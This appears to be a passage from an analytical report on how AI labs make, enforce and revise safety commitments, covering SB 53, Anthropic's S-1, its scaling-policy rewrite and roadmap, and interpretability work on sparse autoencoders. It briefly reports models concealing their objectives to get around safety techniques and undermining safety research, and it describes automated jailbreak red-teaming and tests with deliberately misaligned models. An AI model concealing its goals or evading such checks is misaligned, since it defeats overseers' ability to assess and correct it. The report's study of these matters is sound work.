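OpenAI got the point for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Closing the Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off date did not affect its score. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company had also done something contradictory, because they thought the wording was too vague to justify a stricter test. They also excluded leaks and media reports, which provided almost all the evidence about the team's compute. Under these rules, a company could have cut its safety research by 90% and kept the point.

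This isn't really the researchers' fault, since the companies had promised so little. Wang and colleagues doubt that such broad commitments mean much. They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want companies to report their progress, for example after six months, and to say whether they changed anything because of a commitment. Because outsiders can't count a lab's computer chips, such reports would help more than a better rubric in checking research promises.

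### Trackers and critics

There are several other scorecards, including two that Wang and colleagues mention. AI Lab Watch keeps a page on labs' commitments, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers each year on 100 indicators of openness, including openness about the data and compute behind a model. A list of commitments helps readers spot quiet redefinitions, like OpenAI's shift from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, because they can compare the new wording with the old. A transparency score is less useful for this, since a lab that openly reported cutting its safety research could score higher than one that kept the research going and published nothing about it.

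Ranking Digital Rights, an index that has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015, provides some evidence on whether scorecards matter. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2024 study of its 2018 edition drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. So a scorecard can probably raise *q* if somebody campaigns with it, though that doesn't mean the companies will then behave differently.

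Individual critics keep records too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the post's author complains that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. But it is hard to hold the company to an impression, because it can reply that it never made such a promise. Critics can much more easily check a written commitment that includes a figure or a date, such as "20%" or "by 2027".

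Labs also report on themselves. Anthropic maintains a Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, that covers how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. The company also logs changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These records save outsiders a lot of searching, but Anthropic decides what to include.

### California's SB 53

California turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties on 1 January 2026, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then asked experts to develop a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Many of the new law's requirements were already familiar. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* notes that 16 companies had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks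 for managing severe risks.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report on how they evaluated and reduced those risks, according to Lawfare. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* adds that developers must update their frameworks every year and send regulators quarterly summaries.

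The developer must then follow its own framework. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a frontier lab. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a lab more than the penalty.

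To enforce SB 53, the attorney general would first have to find out about a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report safety violations, but it may not cover an employee who complains that a research team has too few chips.

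Most research goals appear to fall outside the law. OpenAI's 20% pledge and Anthropic's 2027 goal are not descriptions of how a lab manages catastrophic risk, so missing them would not in itself be a violation. There are two ways a research promise could come under SB 53:

- A lab could write it into its framework. If a framework said that the lab would scan every new model with interpretability tools before release, skipping a scan would be a violation.
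- A lab could mislead people about it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a lab manages it, which might cover a lab that claimed to rely on a research programme it had already closed.

The first of these could cause a little lock-in, since the lab would have a legal reason to keep scanning after it had stopped trusting the scans. But to stop, it would only have to amend the framework and explain why. The law makes a silent change riskier than an open one, which should roughly suit someone worried about both lock-in and empty promises.

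### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. On 26 October it filed an S-1, the registration document required before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing.

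Anthropic writes in its S-1 filing that frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", but it does not commit to a particular amount. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

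That last warning is in tension with the 2027 goal, because it implies that detecting problems might get harder. The company could sincerely mean both, since one is an aim and the other a risk, but the contrast shows how differently a company writes when it may have to defend its words in court.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out slowing down alone. On this reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company, but will carry out the rest of a proposal called Pacing the Frontier only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

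New shareholders have little power to change any of this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the directors, and the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements make it harder for investors either to push the company out of safety research or to make it keep a promise.

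### When a broken promise creates liability

Selling shares to the public gives investors a way to sue. In general, buyers can claim compensation if the registration document contained a false or misleading statement of fact that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and the share price fell. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, such as a blog post or an interview, they usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

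If a publicly traded lab says it spends 10% of its compute on safety research but spends only 3%, it has made a false statement of fact. If it says instead that it aims to detect most model problems by 2027 and fails, it has probably done nothing wrong, as long as it meant what it said. A harder case is a lab that keeps repeating the goal after its leaders have privately given up on it, because investors could argue that it misled them about its plans.

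Listing therefore makes it riskier for a lab to misreport an input pledge or keep up a hollow outcome goal, but not to abandon either one openly. It also encourages labs to warn investors that their safeguards could fall behind, because a company that has done so is harder to sue when they do. However, US courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already had. The State of AI describes the choice Anthropic faced before it filed. Being frank about the dangers would give material to people who wanted to sue it, while playing them down would contradict what its own alignment researchers had said on record.

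But investors can only recover money they have lost, and they may not lose any when a lab drops safety research. Share prices did not change significantly when companies missed their emissions targets. If a lab moved compute from alignment to a profitable product, its shares might well go up.

### Firmer enforcement and vaguer promises

A lab that expects to pay more for breaking a promise also has more reason to be careful about making one. Suppose that announcing a precise research goal is worth 5 units to a lab in recruits and goodwill, that a vague goal is worth 3, and that there is a 50% chance the lab will later change course. If changing course costs it 2 after a precise promise and 1 after a vague one, it can expect to gain

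5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 from the precise goal, and

3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 from the vague one.

The lab announces the precise goal. If better enforcement then raises the penalty for dropping a precise goal to 6, the expected gain from announcing one falls to 2. The lab then prefers to be vague, so better enforcement has led to a worse promise.

Firmer enforcement would make the remaining precise promises more believable, because a lab with only a 10% chance of changing course would still choose a precise goal, with an expected gain of 4.4 against 2.9 for a vague one. But research is uncertain, so an honest lab with an exploratory agenda may be quite likely to change course for good reasons, and it would be among the first to switch to vague promises.

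The recommendations from Wang and colleagues run into this problem. The 16 companies that signed the White House commitments plausibly did so partly because the wording required so little of them. SB 53 avoids part of the difficulty by requiring large developers to publish a framework rather than stay silent, but it leaves them a lot of freedom over its contents.

It may be better to penalise labs for concealing changes to promised research than for making them. A lab would have to report what it spent on a promised programme and, if it stopped the programme, say when and why. In the example, the penalty for an openly explained change might then stay near 2, and the precise goal would still be worth announcing.

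### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

To satisfy SB 53, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It could perhaps have adapted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it had published voluntarily since 2023.

In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, which are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin wrote that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the use of models inside the company. Internal use matters a good deal when models do much of a lab's research, including its safety research. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that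 would have overridden significant parts of state law.

In a long reply, as Mowshowitz recounts it, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the later rewriting of the RSP as necessary for flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", raising the standard for other companies by showing that a leading company can build AI responsibly. Amodei listed decisions that had lost the company money or political goodwill, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and its support for SB 53.

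Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. This is decent evidence that Anthropic was not trying to escape regulation altogether. It could still have wanted to promise as little as possible in the document that the state can enforce, as the argument about vaguer promises predicts. If Calvin is right, the enforceable document is weaker on internal deployment, where a firm promise would be most inconvenient for Anthropic.

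A more innocent explanation is that SB 53 sets out what a framework has to cover, and a company's lawyers might prefer a document written for that purpose to one full of research plans and open questions. Keeping the two apart could also protect the voluntary policy, because a company that had to defend every sentence in court would probably remove the ambitious ones. But Anthropic also removed binding rules from the RSP only two months later, which weakens this explanation.

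Amodei's appeal to flexibility is much more convincing for research than for safeguards. A lab should be free to drop interpretability, or any other method, if it finds a better one. But a rule about when a lab may use a dangerous model internally has to hold even when the lab is under pressure and would rather not follow it.

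## Anthropic replaces binding rules with a public roadmap, February to October 2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic then dropped that rule and published the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it is free to revise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, has explained how he thinks the old rules misdirected the company's safety work. Of the public accounts, his comes closest to an insider's description of lock-in at a frontier lab.

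### How the old rules worked

The RSP consisted mainly of conditional rules. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each with an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards required for models that capable. ASL-3 mostly dealt with models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required Anthropic to make such a model hard to jailbreak and its weights hard to steal. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. If Anthropic didn't have the safeguards that a model's capabilities required, it would have to stop training or hold the model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment".

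When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that employees would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, so the work would get done. It had also hoped that other labs would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade governments to act. The company had expected some later safeguards, such as stopping state-backed attackers from misusing its models, to be too hard to achieve alone. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached those levels.

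Anthropic could always avoid the policy's requirements by amending the policy or invoking an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

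### What changed on 24 February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. It had previously required protection against states stealing the weights of more capable models, but it now made this a recommendation to the industry. It also dropped its commitment to pause. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were less careful, but now starts from weaker ones that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

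Anthropic promised two new kinds of document to make up for this. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The roadmap sets what Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic said it would publicly grade its own progress toward them.

Anthropic dropped the pause mainly because it believed less careful rivals would carry on while it stopped. The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the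 later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### Karnofsky's case against the old rules

Karnofsky helped invent these policies, working on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a new version of its policy the following month. He explained his reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), published on the day of the change.

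Karnofsky credits the old rules with making Claude harder to jailbreak. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, largely because of pressure from the RSP. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms applied the same rules. People with other priorities helped because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have got this far without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

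Karnofsky thinks the effect on security was more mixed. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy out something as large as a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't have to, in which case Anthropic could probably have met the standard without the data limits.

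Karnofsky thought ASL-4 and ASL-5 had the worst effects. People generally took them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon, but they no longer had the urgency that had helped with ASL-3.

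These levels also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

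Put in terms of incentives, his argument is that a target motivates safety work only to the extent that the work improves the chance of meeting it. Suppose the penalty for missing a target is 10 units, and a big effort raises a lab's chance of meeting it from 30% to 80%. The effort is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 units to the lab. If the penalty for missing a much harder target is 100 units, but the same effort raises the chance only from 0 to 1%, the effort is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. If the lab can instead decide that the harder target does not apply yet, it avoids the full 100-unit penalty.

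Karnofsky therefore wants goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares them to a runner's personal best, which he finds more motivating in a 5 km race than the world record. While preparing the roadmap, he and his colleagues asked whether the people who would do the work thought each goal was feasible, and what might make the company regret setting it. He accepts that embarrassment and bad performance reviews are a weaker threat than a halt to training, but he thinks much of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing a goal was public.

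He also gives an example of pressure that worked without a fixed rule. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later considered changing a safeguard, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk but didn't prohibit them.

### How much the old rules locked in

Karnofsky says the old policy distorted Anthropic's work every day. The revision took about a year from when he began to push for it, and he says he wished it had been much faster. He was only one employee, and some of that year went into writing the replacement, so the delay doesn't show that the company as a whole had lost confidence in its rules a year before it changed them. But a year is a long time in AI, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked.

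The lock-in he describes also differs from the kind that worries critics of public research goals. Anthropic had committed to standards of protection, not to methods, but a standard that emphasised the theft of weights led the company to a few measures against that threat. This effect is narrower than continuing a whole research programme after it has failed, though the mechanism is similar.

It is unclear how much research the RSP influenced. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had been oriented around the policy. Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound "remotely right", and that the RSP had provided a framework for a lot of work that would have made sense anyway. Habryka then lowered his estimate to about 15–20% of the work at the company. Both were guessing, but if the lower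 estimate is right, most of Anthropic's safety researchers would have done much the same work without the policy.

Habryka also thought the policy had affected people outside the company. He guessed that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved to plans built on conditional rules, which need tests of dangerous capabilities to trigger them. He now considers these plans a huge waste of resources. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that interest in such tests came before the rules, that the tests are useful for other things, and that most people in AI safety work on neither the tests nor the rules. If Habryka is partly right, a lab's promise may do most of its harm to outsiders who plan their careers around it and have no say when the lab revises it.

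Karnofsky's account is limited as evidence. He was defending a decision he had promoted, and one commenter complained that others were ignoring his financial interest in Anthropic through marriage. He also cannot separate the effect of announcing the rules from the effect of having them. A secret policy that required a pause would have created the same temptation to find models harmless, although Anthropic could have amended it without outsiders accusing the company of breaking a promise.

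### The people who relied on the promise

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to its commitments. Some said Anthropic was aiming for security that could withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve this. He had answered that such security was unachievable and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it.

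He also quoted an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said his claim was about the policy's text, not about whether that text might change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, amends its privacy policy a week later, and then shares them.

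Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought that Habryka had taken this exchange out of context but agreed with the broader complaint. In comments reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Thomas wrote that much of the first RSP, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and accepted a share of the blame. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment.

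The LessWrong commenter aysja objected that if the threat of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risks, this cast serious doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, yet Anthropic's solution was to remove the threat. Aysja also thought that few people could have expected Anthropic to abandon the conditional rules altogether, and that many had made career decisions because of them.

Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that feeling an unhealthy pressure doesn't prove that a company is badly governed. He guessed that the claims about people relying on the promise were partly true, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Habryka's conversations provide some of those specifics. Karnofsky also admitted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible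 for that.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old rules were unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon them. Mowshowitz praises the company for announcing the change before it had to break a rule. But both want Anthropic to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz points out that only public anger enforced the commitments, so it makes little sense to treat that anger as another reason to stop making them. He expects the new goals to help somewhat, but to offer little protection if Anthropic later decides it doesn't want to do something.

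Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and the escape clause had already made the commitment conditional. Keeping the rule and then using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger from its rivals' models, and they preferred an open change to that. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could have added minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals, which would amount to an input pledge.

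Karnofsky wants to make it hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. That requires outsiders who can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the roadmap gives them some information to judge by.

### The roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic (2026) writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that some changes to its goals may reflect a better understanding of how to reduce risks. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". A shift in priorities is harder to classify, because it could be a sensible reallocation of effort or a way to present work that has fallen behind.

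The change log had 12 entries by 19 October 2026, and Anthropic keeps the old wording of closed goals in *Previous goals* (2026). The last three goals in this table presumably date from February like the others, since the log does not show them being added later.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Changes | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two projects chosen; first milestone of one moved from 15 May to 30 September | Initial goal met by 2 April; both projects "broadly achieved" |
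| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Follow-up goal considered but not set | Completed 29 March |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None stated | None | Counted as complete on 8 July; two new policy goals set |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Deadline for publishing updates reworded on 10 July | Retired |
| Internal red-teaming at least as good as the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed 6 October |
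| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Not in summary | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not in summary | None | Open |
| "Leveling up" security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Not in summary | Two areas added on 19 October | Open |

Four of the eight goals were complete, three were still open, and Anthropic had retired one. It had high confidence in two of the goals and met both roughly on time. This is a decent record for eight months, but those two goals only required the company to write a report and start some projects.

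The red-teaming goal was harder. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It tested an automated system on eight questions from the bounty against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks to months. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only filters for biological ones, and Anthropic judged the result itself. Even so, Anthropic finished a difficult piece of research almost three months early, which supports Karnofsky's view that people work well towards a goal they can reach.

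### Which changes were justified

The delayed security milestone was part of a project on how Anthropic would work under extreme protection, including on networks cut off from the outside. The company had planned to list the necessary components and estimate costs and timelines by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could speed up work on the "leveling up" goal, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

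The delay looks mostly like a shift of priorities, with some evidence behind it. It also fits Karnofsky's complaint that the old rules had drawn attention away from ordinary security. But Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether the work was on schedule until then. Priorities had shifted again by October, when Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, but hadn't focused on physical security "in favor of other work".

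The project may also be a small example of a public goal helping by keeping work going. In May the company had doubts about isolated networks but still promised to finish the first phase. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. That is less demanding than moving all of its research onto isolated networks, so the earlier doubts may still have been correct. But a team with no public milestone might have dropped the project in May and learned less.

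Anthropic's other moonshot project aimed to prove that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, so that the company could detect tampering by an attacker. Anthropic built a working prototype, then broadened the project's name from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because there were several ways to get the assurance it wanted. It kept the original goal but loosened its commitment to a particular method.

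Data retention is harder to classify. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic wrote in February that it would study the problem and set new roadmap goals based on the study. In the details, however, it promised only that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. On 5 May, six days before the deadline, it announced that it would not publish one. It said it was undertaking a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it.

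So Anthropic kept its literal promise and apparently gave the subject more attention. But outsiders lost a public date they could use to check whether the work gets done. The decision seems to reflect a different view of how to manage the project, and there is no sign that the company had failed to do the work.

On 10 July, Anthropic changed its deadline for publishing updates to Claude's Constitution, the document in which it explains what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and which principles Claude should follow. The company had promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". After the change, the 90 days began when it deployed a model trained on the new text, either internally or externally. For example, if Anthropic revised the text internally on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September.

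Anthropic called this a clarification, and its staff may always have understood the promise this way. The new rule is reasonable, since a draft matters much less before the company uses a model trained on it. But the rule gives Anthropic more time, and the company cited no evidence for the change in the log. By the roadmap's standard, Anthropic should at least have acknowledged that it was relaxing the promise.

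By contrast, Anthropic made the "leveling up" goal more ambitious. It was building more of its own data centres, so it added goals for their physical security and for the security of its computing platform.

### The retired alignment goal

The roadmap's alignment section had only one goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which is the most relevant here because it included a test of interpretability. Besides keeping the public text up to date, Anthropic promised two main kinds of work by 1 October 2026.

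Anthropic would check a representative sample of the data and rewards it used in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It would look for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect. The company had moderate confidence that it could do this.

Anthropic would also carry out systematic alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave and whether this fits the spirit of the Constitution. These had to use both interpretability and other methods, and Anthropic would aim for interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would thoroughly test its own arguments that a model was safe, probably by checking whether the assessment process caught deliberately misaligned models. The assessments would cover significantly more capable models before public release, and certain internal models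 within a reasonable time after Anthropic began using them. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did, partly because interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

This was a much better research target than the company's aim of detecting most model problems by 2027. It was meant to test whether interpretability added anything to the alternatives, and even a negative answer would have been useful. It also had a stated confidence level and a near-term date.

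On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". Its explanation covers several results that are best judged separately.

The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A more recent run on another sample flagged nothing. This is the clearest case in the log of a lab dropping promised safety work because the work didn't seem useful. If the announcement had been binding, Anthropic would probably have kept the check for appearances.

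The evidence is not conclusive, though, because a check can find nothing new either when the data are clean or when the check is poor at finding problems. If 10 serious conflicts remained after the existing reviews, and the new check had an independent 10% chance of catching each one, it would miss all 10 about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). Anthropic could have measured the check's sensitivity by planting known conflicts in the data, but the log doesn't include such a test.

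Anthropic tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models and published the findings in its Risk Reports, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It gave no reason. It had expressed high confidence in the parts of the goal that did not depend on interpretability, and had written in February that its earlier tests were too limited to count as thorough. Without evidence that more testing would have been a waste, this looks like a failure to execute, though it could also have been an unexplained shift of priorities. Either way, this change fits worst with the company's standard for acceptable revisions.

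The result on interpretability is ambiguous. Anthropic reported that these methods had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from them. But the original goal concerned whether interpretability revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, and the evidence in the system cards could simply confirm what those tests had already shown. Anthropic also didn't say in its explanation whether the assessments covered all the internal models that the goal was meant to include.

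After the deadline, Anthropic marked the goal "retired" rather than missed. It said it was taking time to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more about its thinking. That is a legitimate reason to withdraw a goal, but the company could have graded each part first. By waiting until after the deadline and giving the whole goal a single label, it made a partial failure harder to see, although readers who study the log can still find the admission about testing.

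Retiring the goal left alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal. The "eyes on everything" goal partly covers alignment, because Anthropic wants to monitor its internal systems for signs that Claude is departing from the Constitution. The company also kept its promise to update the public text. Later in the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks is plausible as soon as early 2027.

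According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the RSP commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals once its models can automate research to a specified degree. If Anthropic retires a goal without replacing it, this commitment covers less, even if the RSP's wording stays the same.

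## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability agendas, 2025 to 2026

For years, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. Both teams have since turned to less ambitious work that could help with safety sooner. Google DeepMind's team, which had no public goal with a deadline, announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, nineteen months after Amodei set the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Comparing the two is about as close as outsiders can get to an experiment on whether a public goal delays a change of direction, though the labs differ in many other ways.

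### How a sparse autoencoder works

Both teams had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). As a language model processes each piece of text, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a model fits in extra concepts by representing each one as a pattern across many neurons.

Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and has to represent bridges, taxes and cakes. It could use the pattern (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for cakes. These patterns point in three evenly spaced directions. The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it would be hard to tell what that neuron was for by looking at it alone.

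An SAE is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the concepts. Its first half turns the activations, *x*, into a longer list of features, *f*. Its second half tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

(error in rebuilding *x*) + λ × (number of active features),

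or something close to it. A larger λ means fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. In the example, an SAE with one feature for each direction would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into 0 for bridges, 1 for taxes and 0 for cakes. If a text was about bridges and taxes at once, the two patterns would add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same SAE would report both concepts at half strength. The method therefore works best when few concepts are active at a time.

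Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find, so it might find one they hadn't thought of. If the features were clear and complete, researchers could in principle check every one for anything dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety. Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing exercise, came to think that this plan was why many people, maybe most, were excited about SAEs.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE's features with, so researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. This measure can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of those features.

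### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's team reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open-weight model.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples. These included harmful requests, some with jailbreaks, and innocent tasks that contained a harmful request, such as counting the words in it. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capitals. Both the harmful and the innocent examples contained alarming words, so a detector could do well only by responding to what the user wanted.

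The simpler baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. The team compared this baseline with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features. The team expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

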